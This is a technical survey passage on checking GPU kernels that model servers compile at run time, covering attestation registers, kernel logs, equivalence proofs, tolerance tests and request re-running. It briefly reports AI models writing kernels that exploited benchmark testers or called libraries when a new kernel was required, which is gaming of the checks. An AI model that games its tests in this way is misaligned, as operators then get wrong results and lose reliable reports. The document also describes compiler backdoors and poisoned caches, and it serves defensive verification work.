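Compiling at boot makes the phone's owner wait. Android can instead compile before the restart, but apps are running then, and some may be malicious. CompOS (Compilation OS) therefore compiles the code in a protected virtual machine, isolated from Android. Rahman believes CompOS is a version of Microdroid, a stripped-down Android for virtual machines (*How Google Will Use Virtualization in Android 13*, 2025).

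According to the Android Open Source Project's *Use cases*, the goal is to "truthfully compile verified input" even though Android is an untrusted client. Android can't alter the output, but it can make the compilation fail, in which case the phone compiles at boot as before.

Android supplies the input files, and the virtual machine checks each one against a root hash from a package that it has mounted. According to source code from the Android Open Source Project (2021), the virtual machine then runs `odrefresh` and, if the compilation succeeds, signs `compos.info`, a list of all the output files. It rejects processor types and folder names that it doesn't expect. But it passes on one setting, the compiler filter, without checking it against a list. According to a comment in the code, the compiler should reject an invalid value, and the developers don't try to prevent attacks that only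 slow the phone down.

The signing key depends on the software in the virtual machine. Android derives it from the machine's profile in DICE, a scheme for deriving keys from the code that a device loads. The profile reflects the mounted packages and settings such as whether debugging is on. If an intruder starts a virtual machine with an altered compiler, that machine gets a different key, and Android rejects its signature.

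At the next boot, `odsign` can run a verification tool from the same source code. The tool starts the virtual machine, requests its public key and checks the signature on `compos.info`. An earlier version signed each file separately. The change titled *Verify pending artifacts using compos.info* replaced those signatures with a single signed list of paths and root hashes, which would also suit a cache of many small kernels.

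The `odsign` signature shows that a file hasn't changed since trusted boot code recorded it. The CompOS signature also identifies the software that compiled the file, and it can be trusted even if Android was compromised at the time. CompOS is an optional component, so not every Android phone has it.

For ordinary apps, Android 16 can skip compilation on the phone. Android Authority's *Android 16 has a new trick to speed up app installation* (2025) explains that the Play Store can deliver the compiled code in a new kind of file, SDM, mainly to help cheap phones with slow processors. In April 2025 the feature didn't appear to be in use yet. Zhang's *Add install-time SDM signature verification* added a check that stops the installation unless the SDM file and the app are signed with the same key.

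This is the signed-cache remedy again, but the user doesn't have to trust a new signer. An operator could likewise sign a kernel cache with the key that signed the server image. However, a cache's signature doesn't prove that the machine code came from the app's published code.

### What a confidential model server attests today

Intel's TDX, a technology for confidential virtual machines, hashes a virtual machine's initial contents when the host creates it and keeps the hash in a protected register. A remote user can request a signed report that includes the hash. As *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains, the user of a model server checks this report along with another from the GPU. The hardware also encrypts the connection between the CPU and GPU, so the host can't read prompts or weights sent over it.

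The TDX measurement covers software that the machine loads at launch. Like a build attestation, it can include Triton but not the kernels that Triton will generate. It does help with one of the unknowns, the NVIDIA driver. The driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine instead of on the host, so the operator can include it in the measured image.

The GPU's own report sounds more promising. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent security study, it contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or configuration. The verifier downloads signed reference values from NVIDIA and compares them with the report. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to that service lists six things that it measures:

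- fixed hardware settings
- the GPU's firmware, including its video BIOS
- the state of the hardware after it starts up
- "runtime / dynamic states" of the GPU
- the microcode that the driver loads onto the GPU
- signed data in a proprietary format

NVIDIA generates the reference values when it builds the driver and the firmware, so it can't know the digest of a kernel that a customer's server will compile months later. The fourth item therefore seems not to cover such kernels, though it could be taken to include them. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists every claim that a verification can return, including the driver version, the firmware checks and whether debugging is on, and none of them concerns an application's kernels. The examples of reference values on a wiki of the internet standards body, the IETF, are for GPU drivers, firmware and network equipment. NVIDIA says that GPU attestation proves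 the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware.

The word "driver" is misleading in NVIDIA's attestation measurements. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that the GPU still passed attestation after they loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's Linux kernel module. A reply explained that the GPU signs measurements of the firmware that the driver loads onto it, and that NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". The user concluded that the virtual machine's own measurements have to cover the driver. This matters for run-time code because the driver compiles PTX.

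Encryption doesn't fill the gap either. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* infers that kernels must travel to the GPU in encrypted form, but the researchers couldn't confirm this because NVIDIA's software for this step is closed. Encryption would stop the host from changing a kernel on the way, but it would also protect a malicious kernel that came from inside the virtual machine.

### Recording each kernel before it loads

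TDX also has registers that software can update while the virtual machine runs. The Linux kernel documentation lists four of these in Linux 6.16, each holding a 48-byte SHA-384 hash. Sathyanarayanan (2025) likens them to the registers in a TPM, the security chip in many PCs. According to *tsm*, a proposal to the Linux kernel's developers, Arm's and RISC-V's designs for confidential virtual machines have similar registers, and all of them include the register values in their signed reports. *tsm* doesn't list AMD's SEV-SNP, so a server using it would probably need a virtual TPM instead.

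Software can't set such a register to a value of its choice. It can only extend it:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(kernel))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings of bytes. If a server loads kernel A and then kernel B, starting from a register full of zeros (R₀), the register takes these values:

R₁ = H(R₀ ‖ H(A))

R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ H(B))

As a toy example, suppose that the digests of A and B are 42 and 17, and that extending the register means multiplying its value by 7, adding the digest and keeping the last two digits. If the register starts at 0, it holds 42 after A. After B, it holds 11, because 7 × 42 + 17 = 311.

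| What the server loads | After the first kernel | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 42 | 11 |
| B, then A | 17 | 61 |
| An altered A with digest 43, then B | 43 | 18 |
| A only | 42 | 42 |

The final value alone doesn't tell a verifier which kernels the server loaded, so the server also keeps a log:

```text
1   fused_add.cubin     42
2   fused_norm.cubin    17
```

The verifier requests the log and a signed report containing the register value, 11. It replays the log, starting from zero and extending with 42 and then 17. If the result is 11, the log is complete and in the right order. If an intruder has deleted the second line, the replay gives 42 and the verifier rejects the log. The log can be kept in an ordinary file because any change to it would make the replayed value differ from the register value.

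(The toy rule is easy to cheat. A log with the single digest 11 would also match. With SHA-384, nobody knows a practical way to find a false log that gives the right value.)

The server has to extend the register before it passes the kernel to the driver. Otherwise, a malicious kernel could run before the server recorded it, and could perhaps stop the server from ever doing so. Once the server has recorded the kernel, nobody can remove the entry until the virtual machine restarts.

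Recording should take little time. At an assumed speed of 500 MB per second, hashing an 80 KB kernel would take 0.16 milliseconds, far less than compiling it.

The best place to record a kernel is the call that passes it to the driver. Triton, FlashInfer and TensorRT all have to make that call, as do PyTorch and vLLM when they load kernels from caches that TCE doesn't see. If a library passes PTX, the log will identify the PTX but not the final instructions. The server could refuse PTX, or the verifier could rely on the measured driver to compile it correctly. The generated Python wrappers that launch the kernels would also need log entries.

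An altered cubin from a poisoned cache would appear in the log under its own digest, even if its cache key was correct. The log would be less reliable after an intruder took control of the server. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that server processors generally lack access controls inside a confidential virtual machine. Privileged malicious code could therefore load a kernel without recording it, although it couldn't erase earlier entries. The log is most reliable for the period before the first request, when outsiders have had little chance to attack the server. The server could add a marker to the log at the end of that period so that a verifier can separate start-up kernels from later ones.

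Users would also have to repeat the check, because a report they obtain at nine o'clock can't include a kernel the server compiles at ten.

Chantasantitam and colleagues survey related work and name no system that logs compiled GPU kernels in this way. They mention Sentry, which checks models and data sets against signed digests as they enter GPU memory, and PAL\*M, which attests properties of large generative models on confidential GPUs. Their survey is short and covers research systems, so a company could have built such a log without appearing in it.

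### Which kernels should a verifier accept?

Even with a complete log, the verifier must decide whether the log's contents are acceptable. It can accept only digests it already knows, which means checking K in the formula K = digest(compile(image, E)), where E is everything outside the image that affects the compilation. Or it can accept whatever a measured compiler produced, which means checking the image and E and trusting the compiler's output.

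Known digests work well for kernels compiled in advance or with fixed settings. Autotuning causes trouble because timing noise can change which candidate wins, and with it the digest. A verifier can handle this by listing the digest of every candidate. For a model with ten tuned operations and ten candidates for each, the list has 100 digests, although the server could end up with any of 10¹⁰ combinations. The list can be this short only because the log lets the verifier check each kernel separately. The register value alone would not allow this, because it depends on load order, and even one fixed set of ten kernels can load in 3,628,800 different orders.

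Someone also has to compile those 100 candidates for each GPU model and compiler version. This is most of the work of building a signed cache, so an operator who has done it might as well ship the compiled kernels.

Trusting a measured compiler avoids that work. The verifier needs one digest for the server image, which includes Triton and the other compilers, and accepts any kernel they produce. Both `odsign` and CompOS work on this principle. But measuring the image isn't enough, because the compiler's inputs can also change its output. With `TRITON_KERNEL_OVERRIDE=1`, for example, an unmodified copy of Triton will use a handwritten kernel.

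The server should therefore also extend the register with its start-up options, environment variables, custom passes and model configuration before it compiles anything, and the verifier should compare them with approved values. An unchecked compiler pass on a model server could change the answers, whereas CompOS can leave its compiler filter unchecked because the developers expect a slow phone at worst.

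Caches need special care under this policy because a cached kernel comes from an earlier run, and the measured compiler may never have produced it. The server could start with an empty cache every time, which would slow startup. Or it could sign its cache with a key that only a virtual machine with the same measurements can obtain, as CompOS does.

| Event | Verifier that accepts known digests | Verifier that accepts a measured compiler's output |
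|---|---|---|
| The autotuner picks a different candidate | Rejects it unless the list includes every candidate | Accepts it |
| The operator upgrades Triton | Needs new digests for the affected kernels | Needs a new digest for the image |
| An intruder alters a cached kernel | Rejects it | Accepts it unless the server empties or authenticates its cache |
| An official compiler release contains a backdoor | Rejects the kernels only if a clean compiler produced the reference digests | Accepts them |

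The last row describes an attack like ImpNet and is the most serious weakness of both policies.

Trusting the measured compiler is the more practical policy for an operator who uses autotuning. The server should still log every kernel's digest, even if no verifier has a list to compare it with, so that the operator can find the affected servers if a compiler fault is discovered later. An operator who has pinned every tuning choice can use the strict policy, and should, because it doesn't depend on having listed all the compiler's inputs correctly.

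### After the kernel has loaded

A log made at loading time can't show what a kernel does afterwards. GPU programs can have the same memory bugs as CPU programs. CPUs have had an execute-permission bit for years, but *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's GPU memory has none, so the GPU can run instructions from memory that a program can write to. A kernel could therefore put new code on the GPU without the driver loading it or the log recording it.

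*SAGE* (2022) was an early attempt to verify GPU code without special GPU hardware. A protected program on the CPU has the GPU compute a checksum over its own memory, which confirms that a kernel is intact before it runs. Lindenmeier and colleagues explain that this check doesn't detect an attack that redirects an intact kernel while it is running.

WarpGuard, which the researchers presented in July 2026, is meant to catch such attacks. It uses control-flow attestation, in which a verifier checks the path a program took through its code. Before deployment, WarpGuard maps the legitimate paths through each kernel. During a run, it records the path taken and sends the record to the verifier, which checks for steps that aren't on the map. The GPU runs threads in groups of 32 that normally follow the same path, so WarpGuard records one entry per group instead of 32.

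It also records each kernel launch, including a hash of the kernel, the number of threads and the place in the CPU program that requested the launch. These records can reveal attacks that a log of loaded kernels would miss. Suppose a robot has two approved vision models, and an attacker makes it run the wrong one, which rarely reports obstacles. Both models' kernels are legitimate and would be in the log. With WarpGuard, the verifier has a list of the kernels allowed at each point in the CPU program, so it can detect the switch.

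In the main security test, the researchers reproduced a known attack that overflows a buffer on the GPU. The attack diverted a kernel into a function that adds 10 instead of 1, and the verifier flagged the illegal step. They didn't test altered or switched kernels, but argued from the design that WarpGuard would detect them. The prototype only prints the launch records for a person to inspect.

The hash in those records is 64-bit FNV-1a, which isn't cryptographic, so an attacker could probably construct another kernel with the same hash. The paper defines the hash over each instruction's position and opcode (the part that specifies the operation), but says elsewhere that it covers all the instruction bytes. If it leaves out the operands, changing `v + 1` to `v + 2` might not change the hash.

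The researchers ran WarpGuard on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices. The slowdown depends on how much detail it records:

| Workload | Recording each function | Recording each block of instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Eight TensorRT models | 1.9–6.9× | 15.5–120× |
| SPECaccel benchmarks, average | 26.7× | 39.3× |

Most of the overhead comes from the tools that insert the recording code, and the researchers propose adding tracing hardware to future GPUs to reduce it. Even with the best of these results, the operator of a large model server would have to buy nearly twice as many GPUs.

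WarpGuard also excludes run-time code. The verifier needs its map before deployment, but Lindenmeier and colleagues acknowledge that PyTorch may generate new kernels afterwards. A server could presumably draw the map itself just after compiling a kernel, but then the verifier would have to trust the server's map. The design already requires trust in the operating system, the GPU driver and NVIDIA's CUDA software. Because the trace is stored in GPU memory, a hijacked kernel might also be able to erase evidence before the CPU collects it.

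EVOLVE, built by Chantasantitam and colleagues, instead checks whether the operation that a user requested really produced the output. It runs inside a TDX virtual machine. Before deployment, a compiler pass changes the program so that nearly all its memory writes, and every function call whose target isn't fixed in advance, go through a small monitor in the virtual machine's firmware. If code outside the requested operation tries to write to the output, the monitor blocks the write and marks the run as invalid. At the end, the monitor puts the input, the output and the results of its checks into a signed TDX report.

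The tests used decision trees and small neural networks, the largest of which was 29 MB. Requests took 1.07 times as long on average for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for neural networks. In the worst case, they took 3.73 times as long, for a small network that did little arithmetic between writes. Each monitored write added about half a microsecond, and the longest delay was under 2 milliseconds.

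None of the models ran on a GPU. Chantasantitam and colleagues say that EVOLVE's added checks can't detect memory writes on the GPU, where nearly all of a language model's computation happens. NVIDIA's drivers also need an operating system, but the prototype runs programs directly on the firmware without one. Code generated at run time on the CPU would be a problem too, because EVOLVE adds its checks before deployment and assumes that a program can't execute its own data.

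EVOLVE might be more useful for compilation than for the model. Compilation happens on the CPU and its output is a file, so a monitor could in principle show that only the compiler wrote a given cubin. That would support the policy of trusting a measured compiler, since an intruder elsewhere in the virtual machine couldn't alter the cubin unnoticed. However, EVOLVE has to process a program's source code, and NVIDIA doesn't publish the source of `ptxas`, the assembler that writes the cubin.

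## Can generated code be checked without trusting where it came from?

A verifier can check generated code without knowing its history, but what is established depends on the check. Rebuilding a kernel elsewhere shows that its bytes match the compiler's output. An equivalence proof shows that the kernel computes the right function on every input, while a test shows only that its results were close to correct on the inputs tried. Inspection before launch can show that a kernel stays within its own memory, and re-running a request can show whether that one answer was right. All of these checks except rebuilding can expose an approved compiler's mistakes, which a signature or an attested log can't do.

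### Rebuilding the kernel elsewhere

In independent rebuilding, several parties compile the same inputs on separate machines and compare digests. In the formula K = digest(compile(image, E)), they all need the same image and the same E. They have to agree on the GPU architecture, the model configuration, the start-up options, the environment variables and any custom compiler passes, start with empty caches, and pin the autotuner's choices. If the driver will compile any PTX, they also need the same driver version.

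Suppose the operator, the image's publisher and an outside auditor all rebuild the kernel that adds 1. The operator's cubin has the digest `b92e...`, but the other two cubins have `3fa1...`. Because every choice is pinned, this mismatch is strong evidence that something is wrong on the operator's machine. Comparing the Triton IR, the LLVM IR, the PTX and the cubin, in that order, can help the parties locate the problem. The first file that differs shows where the builds diverged.

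If all three digests match, an intruder could have altered the kernel only by making the same change on three machines. But a match doesn't show that the kernel is correct. The parties share a compiler, so a backdoor in an official release, like the one in the ImpNet experiment, or an ordinary compiler bug would reach every copy, however many parties took part. One party could use a different compiler, but then the digests would differ even if both kernels were correct, and the parties would have to compare what the kernels compute.

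### Proving that two kernels compute the same function

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes Volta, a tool that tries to prove that an optimized kernel computes the same function as a simpler reference kernel. Volta reads both kernels as PTX, so it can check kernels written by people, compilers or AI models.

Volta runs each kernel on symbols instead of numbers. Where a GPU would load 0.7 from memory, Volta loads x₀, and each output becomes a formula in the inputs. Volta runs one thread until it reaches a barrier, where threads wait for one another, and then runs the next. It also records which memory each thread reads and writes. If one thread writes to a location that another thread uses, with no barrier between the two accesses, the kernel has a data race, and Volta rejects it because the result could depend on timing. If there is no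 race, the order in which Volta ran the threads can't affect the formulas. Finally, Volta checks whether the two kernels' formulas are equal for all inputs.

Take softmax, which attention uses to turn scores into weights that add up to 1. With two scores, the first output of a simple kernel is

y₀ = exp(x₀) / (exp(x₀) + exp(x₁))

Fast attention kernels first subtract the larger score, M = max(x₀, x₁), which prevents overflow:

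y₀ = exp(x₀ − M) / (exp(x₀ − M) + exp(x₁ − M))

To compare the fractions, Volta can multiply each numerator by the other denominator. Both products expand to

exp(2x₀ − M) + exp(x₀ + x₁ − M)

so the difference is zero and the outputs are equal.

Now suppose that a faulty kernel reads the scores one at a time and doesn't rescale its running total when it meets a larger score. Its denominator is 1 + exp(x₁ − M), and the difference between the products is

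exp(x₀) − exp(2x₀ − M)

If x₀ is the larger score, M = x₀ and the difference is zero, so the faulty kernel would pass a test with the scores in descending order. With x₀ = 0 and x₁ = 1, it returns 0.184 instead of 0.269. Volta would find the fault without trying any numbers, because the two exponents are different expressions.

Volta's method is complete for a class of kernels called structured CTAs, meaning that if it finds two such kernels unequal, some input makes them give different results. (CTA is NVIDIA's term for a thread block, a group of threads that run together.) In structured CTAs, the number of threads and the tensor sizes are known in advance, and no branch or memory address depends on the tensors' contents.

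The guarantee covers formulas made of additions, multiplications and exponentials. It rests on a theorem about sums of the form p₁·exp(h₁) + p₂·exp(h₂) + …, where every p and h is a polynomial and the exponents all differ. Such a sum is zero everywhere only if every p is zero. For large inputs, the fastest-growing exponential dominates the others, so its p must be zero, and the same argument then applies to the remaining terms. Volta also handles `max` in the patterns that attention kernels use, but the theorem doesn't cover those cases.

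Matrix multiplication, convolution and attention usually fit the class. Sorting and top-k selection don't, because the result of each comparison determines what the kernel does next. Volta therefore couldn't check a GPU version of the top-k operation that XLA miscompiled for Claude.

| Kernels that Volta proved correct | Time per kernel |
|---|---|
| Four sums from an NVIDIA tutorial | Under 0.01 s |
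| Seven hand-written matrix multiplications | 121–135 s |
| Three versions of FlashAttention | 158–163 s |
| One convolution written by an AI model | 46 s |
| Three matrix multiplications written by Claude Code | 42–53 s |
| Three matrix multiplications from the TileLang compiler | 4–79 s |

Volta rejected the NVIDIA tutorial's three other versions of the sum for data races. These versions rely on threads staying in step without a barrier, which NVIDIA's GPUs no longer guarantee.

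Volta treats floating-point numbers as exact real numbers. Otherwise it would reject most optimized kernels, because they add terms in a different order from the reference. Volta also treats a conversion between number formats as no change, so a kernel that rounds everything to 16 bits can count as equal to one that keeps 32 bits. The backdoors that compilation activates would also pass Volta's check, because they depend only on rounding.

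Driscoll and colleagues check only the first thread block of each kernel and assume that the others behave the same way. This is a more serious limit for security, because an attacker could write a kernel that behaves correctly in that block and misbehaves elsewhere. In the hand-written matrix tests, each block computes a 64 × 64 tile of a 4096 × 4096 result, so there are 4,096 blocks. At two minutes each, checking them one after another would take almost six days, although the checks could run in parallel.

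*Racer* reported 82 bugs in GPU libraries and describes a tool that also runs kernels on symbols but covers every block. To save time, the tool proves one output correct and reuses the proof wherever the formulas differ only in which inputs they use. One of the 82 was an old vLLM bug in rotary embedding, which encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers. The kernel paired x₀ with x₂ instead of x₁. The correct and buggy formulas differ by s(x₁ − x₂), where s is the sine of the rotation angle, and the tool exposed the error with the concrete input s = 1, x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.

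Out of 2,408 production kernels, the Racer tool proved 1,698 (70.5%) equivalent to a reference in at least one configuration. It rejected 499 (20.7%), for example because an address depended on the data. In a sample of 40 kernels it had proved equivalent, a check took 6 seconds on average. Another tool, Volta, detected only 9 of 82 bugs, mostly because it stopped at instructions it doesn't support.

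Each of these proofs holds only for the tensor sizes and launch settings checked. vLLM's compiled graph accepts any number of tokens up to a limit, so a proof for a batch of 8 tokens may not hold for a batch of 9. Both tools read PTX, but the GPU runs a cubin. An intruder could replace the cubin and leave the PTX unchanged, so the operator should assemble the cubin from the PTX that passed the check. Another party could repeat the assembly and compare the cubins' digests.

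### Proofs written by AI and checked by Lean

A reference kernel can itself be wrong. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) instead uses proofs to compare a kernel with the PyTorch operation it is meant to implement. AI agents write the proofs, and Lean, which checks mathematical proofs step by step, accepts or rejects them. A mistaken agent can waste time and money, but it can't get Lean to accept a false proof.

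The system works in three steps:

1. It proves that the kernel has no data races.
2. An agent divides the kernel into segments, such as the body of a loop, and the system proves that the segments together do what the kernel does.
3. Agents prove that the segments compute the PyTorch operation.

With the AI model GLM 5.3, LARK proved 10 of 12 single-operation kernels written in PTX. With Opus 5.5, it proved all five kernels that combine several operations, including FlashAttention. It also proved 9 of 10 production kernels adapted from vLLM, SGLang and other projects. It rejected the tenth, a softmax kernel, for a data race that testing can't reveal because the kernel discards the value it reads. When the researchers put one deliberate error into each of 42 kernels, LARK rejected all 42.

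Zhang and colleagues capped spending at $50 to $200 per kernel. GLM 5.3 cost about $73 per single-operation kernel it proved. That is cheap compared with an expert's time, but too expensive for a server that generates new kernels whenever somebody changes a setting.

LARK also has gaps that matter for model servers. It rejects kernels that use BF16, the number format language models commonly use, or the asynchronous instructions found in the fastest recent kernels. Nine of the ten production kernels needed small changes in meaning before LARK could process them, such as treating a 64-bit index as 32-bit. The verifier must still trust LARK's model of the GPU and its Lean description of each PyTorch operation, which an AI agent writes and the researchers test but don't prove correct. Like Volta, LARK doesn't account for rounding.

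LARK treats memory as unlimited, so a kernel that writes outside its own buffers can still pass. *KernelArmor* (2026) addresses this fault by having an AI agent annotate a CUDA kernel with the memory each thread may use. The VerCors verifier then proves that, if stated conditions hold when the kernel starts, it stays within those limits.

### What a tolerance can hide

Most developers test kernels instead of proving them correct. They run the kernel and a trusted version, usually PyTorch's uncompiled one, on the same random inputs and compare the outputs. Because honest kernels round differently, the test accepts an output k if it is close enough to the reference r:

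|k − r| ≤ a + b|r|

If a and b are both 0.01 and the correct answer is 1, the test accepts anything from 0.98 to 1.02.

Some errors fall within that margin. *Racer* describes a kernel in the FlagGems library that recovers a variance from a stored value. The kernel should subtract a small constant ε but adds it instead, so the result is too large by 2ε. If ε is 0.00001 and the variance is 1, the error is 0.00002, and the kernel passes the test. But the error always has the same sign, so it can build up over millions of training steps in a way that rounding errors usually don't.

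Backdoors that compilation activates are even harder to find with such a test. If a developer tests a single kernel, the rounding difference that activates the backdoor is well within the tolerance, even if the input contains the trigger. A tolerance small enough to catch it would also reject legitimate kernels. The damage appears only later in the model, when a value crosses the attacker's threshold. A test of the whole model would show a wrong answer only if the test inputs included the trigger.

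Random testing is bad at finding faults that only rare inputs trigger. If a fault appears on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and five tests, that chance is 95%. If only one input in a million triggers the fault, even a thousand tests will miss it 99.9% of the time. Such faults also occur by accident. One library's kernel should replace every value up to a threshold of 0.5 with zero, but it fails when a value is exactly 0.5.

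More tests wouldn't catch every bug. *Racer* estimates that a tester who tried every possible tensor value would find only 47 of the 82 bugs. One of the other 35 is in a kernel that should write 64 results but writes 4,096. The first 64 are right, so the test passes, but the other 4,032 overwrite whatever comes next in GPU memory. Other bugs depend on what an earlier program left in memory, or on which thread runs first. *RESOLVE* (2026) describes a way to look for timing bugs by disturbing a compiled kernel as it runs and checking whether the output changes. The method needs no source code, but it missed some deliberately broken kernels.

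### Kernels that AI models write

AI models now write GPU kernels faster than experts can review them, and vLLM's plan to move away from compiling whole models relies on AI agents to write the replacements. These kernels may also be tailored to the tests they have to pass. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which kernels that passed a benchmark's checks appeared 50 to 120 times faster than they should have, because they exploited the program that tested them.

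*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied six validators, programs that accept or reject AI-written kernels. Each compares outputs on five random inputs, and four of the six use a tolerance of 0.01. The study audited 716 kernels, including some planted controls, and reached a verdict on 569. Of the kernels that a validator had accepted and that received a verdict, 51.7% to 66.9% failed the audit, depending on the validator.

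In most of the failures, the submission called an existing library when the task required a new kernel. This is cheating in a kernel-writing contest, but it may not matter to an operator who only wants correct answers. Wrong outputs should matter to an operator, and the audit found them in 4.0% to 10.1% of accepted kernels in the two main collections. The audit is also stricter than human reviewers. It failed 56.1% to 70.8% of accepted kernels in those collections, while estimates based on a separate human review were 44.2% to 51.6%.

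The validators also wrongly rejected 5.2% to 12.2% of the kernels that passed the audit. A looser tolerance would reject fewer good kernels but let more bad ones through.

To set a tighter tolerance, Li, Song and colleagues measure ordinary rounding error. For each input, they run the reference in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, take a value near the top of the range of differences between the two results, and allow four times that much. The relative part of this tolerance is never above 0.001, a tenth of what most of the validators allow. The audit also calls each kernel several times. One kernel was right on the first call and wrong on the second and third, like the torch.compile bug in which a model failed to keep its position in a list. The audit still missed two of twelve planted faults, one involving an outdated cache and the other a kernel that worked only for certain shapes.

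### Inspecting a kernel before it runs

Lindenmeier and colleagues point out that the software that launches GPU kernels doesn't verify that each kernel is the intended one. *Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) proposes adding a check at that point. Honeycomb analyses GPU code without running it and uses the result to protect applications in software, while many other designs for protected GPU computing need new hardware. Mai and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 2% on small language models such as BERT and NanoGPT.

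*Guardian* (Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the kernel, adding bounds checks to its PTX so that applications sharing a GPU can't access one another's memory.

Both approaches suit run-time code because the checker doesn't need to have seen the kernel before. *ShadowScope* (2025) instead relies on comparing a kernel's behaviour with earlier good runs, which a new kernel doesn't have.

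But limits on memory access don't show that the arithmetic is right. A kernel that adds 2 instead of 1 reads and writes the same locations as the correct one. In a model server, a kernel has legitimate access to every request in its batch, so memory limits around the whole server wouldn't stop it from mixing up two users' data. These checks are better at containing a malicious kernel that tries to steal data from other applications.

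### Running the request again

A verifier can also check the code's answers instead of the code, by running the same requests on a trusted machine. But numerical noise would make a plain comparison raise false alarms.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, remove most of the randomness by giving the server and the verifier the same random seed. Servers such as vLLM choose a token by adding random noise to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. With a shared seed, both sides add the same noise. Here is an invented example at temperature 1, as the verifier calculates it:

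| Token | Score | Shared noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| know | 5.00 | 0.30 | 5.30 |
| have | 4.90 | 0.35 | 5.25 |
| sell | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

The verifier would choose "know". If the server returned "have", the gap would be 0.05, which rounding could explain, but for "sell" it would be 4.20, which rounding almost certainly couldn't. The verifier combines the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold based on honest runs on different GPUs.

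In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With no more than 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly separated honest servers from ones that had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits. Detecting a subtler change, storing the attention data in 8 bits, took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

Rare faults were harder to detect. The researchers simulated a bug that picked randomly between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. For one 30-billion-parameter model, the average gap wasn't enough to distinguish this bug from normal differences between GPUs, but scores that gave more weight to rare, large gaps were.

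That finding matters for backdoors, which also appear rarely. Re-running has an advantage over testing because the attacker supplies the trigger, so the verifier doesn't have to find it. If the verifier re-runs a random 1% of requests and the attacker uses the trigger 100 times, there is a 63% chance of checking at least one of those 100 requests (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The verifier should score each answer separately, since an average over thousands of ordinary tokens could hide one altered answer.

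The verifier also needs different code from the server's. If both load the same kernels from a poisoned cache, both will give the same wrong answer. An uncompiled reference should catch a compiler bug or a backdoor that only compilation activates. But a very different reference also adds differences when nothing is wrong. For the 30-billion-parameter model, switching from vLLM to Hugging Face's software caused differences about as large as storing the attention data in 8 bits, so the verifier has to decide which differences to tolerate.

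Deterministic servers make the comparison simpler. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system in which every honest re-run gives identical bits, so an equality test can settle a dispute. *Vosti* (2026) formally defines this property as producing the same scores, bit for bit, on every run with the same model, configuration, prompt and sampling state, even if the server batches or splits the work differently. But servers that match this closely probably also share a compiler, and an equality test can't expose a flaw common to both.

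All these methods require a verifier who can see users' prompts. Cryptographic proofs can avoid re-running the request, but they are still far too slow. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that one inference with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 took 13.9 hours, after 5.4 hours of one-time preparation, and the system proved only five of the computation's 163 chunks. If it picks those five at random, an error confined to one chunk has about a 3% chance of being in the sample.

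### What the checks cost

| Method | Cost per kernel | Cost per request | Could it run at start-up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rebuilding | One compilation by each party | None | Yes, if the other digests are ready |
| Tolerance test | A few runs of the kernel and reference | None | Yes |
| Honeycomb | One inspection | About 2% on small models | Yes |
| Racer | About 6 s on average | None | Perhaps, for a few kernels |
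| Volta | Up to 163 s for one thread block | None | Too slow for large kernels |
| LARK | A spending cap of $50–200 | None | No, though a server could recheck a finished proof |
| DiFR | None | One pass over each answer checked | No, it needs answers |
| Cryptographic proof | None | 13.9 hours in one test | No |

Re-running a request in DiFR takes less computation than generating the original answer. The verifier already has the full answer, so it can process all the tokens in one pass, which is often three to five times as efficient as generating them. Checking 1% of requests would then add only 0.2% to 0.3% to the computing bill.

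Start-up is a bad time to run equivalence proofs. If a model compiles to 15 kernels and Racer takes 6 seconds to check each one, the proofs add 90 seconds, which would nearly double the 112-second cold start in Red Hat's demonstration. Someone also has to supply a reference to compare each fused kernel against, and the compiler may have created that combination of operations only minutes earlier.

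An operator can instead do this work before deployment. Test servers generate the kernels, a separate machine proves them correct where it can and tests the rest, and the operator signs the digests of the cubins that pass. A production server then only has to hash each cubin and look for the digest among the signed ones. This is the same signed cache, but the operator has evidence of what the kernels compute before signing.
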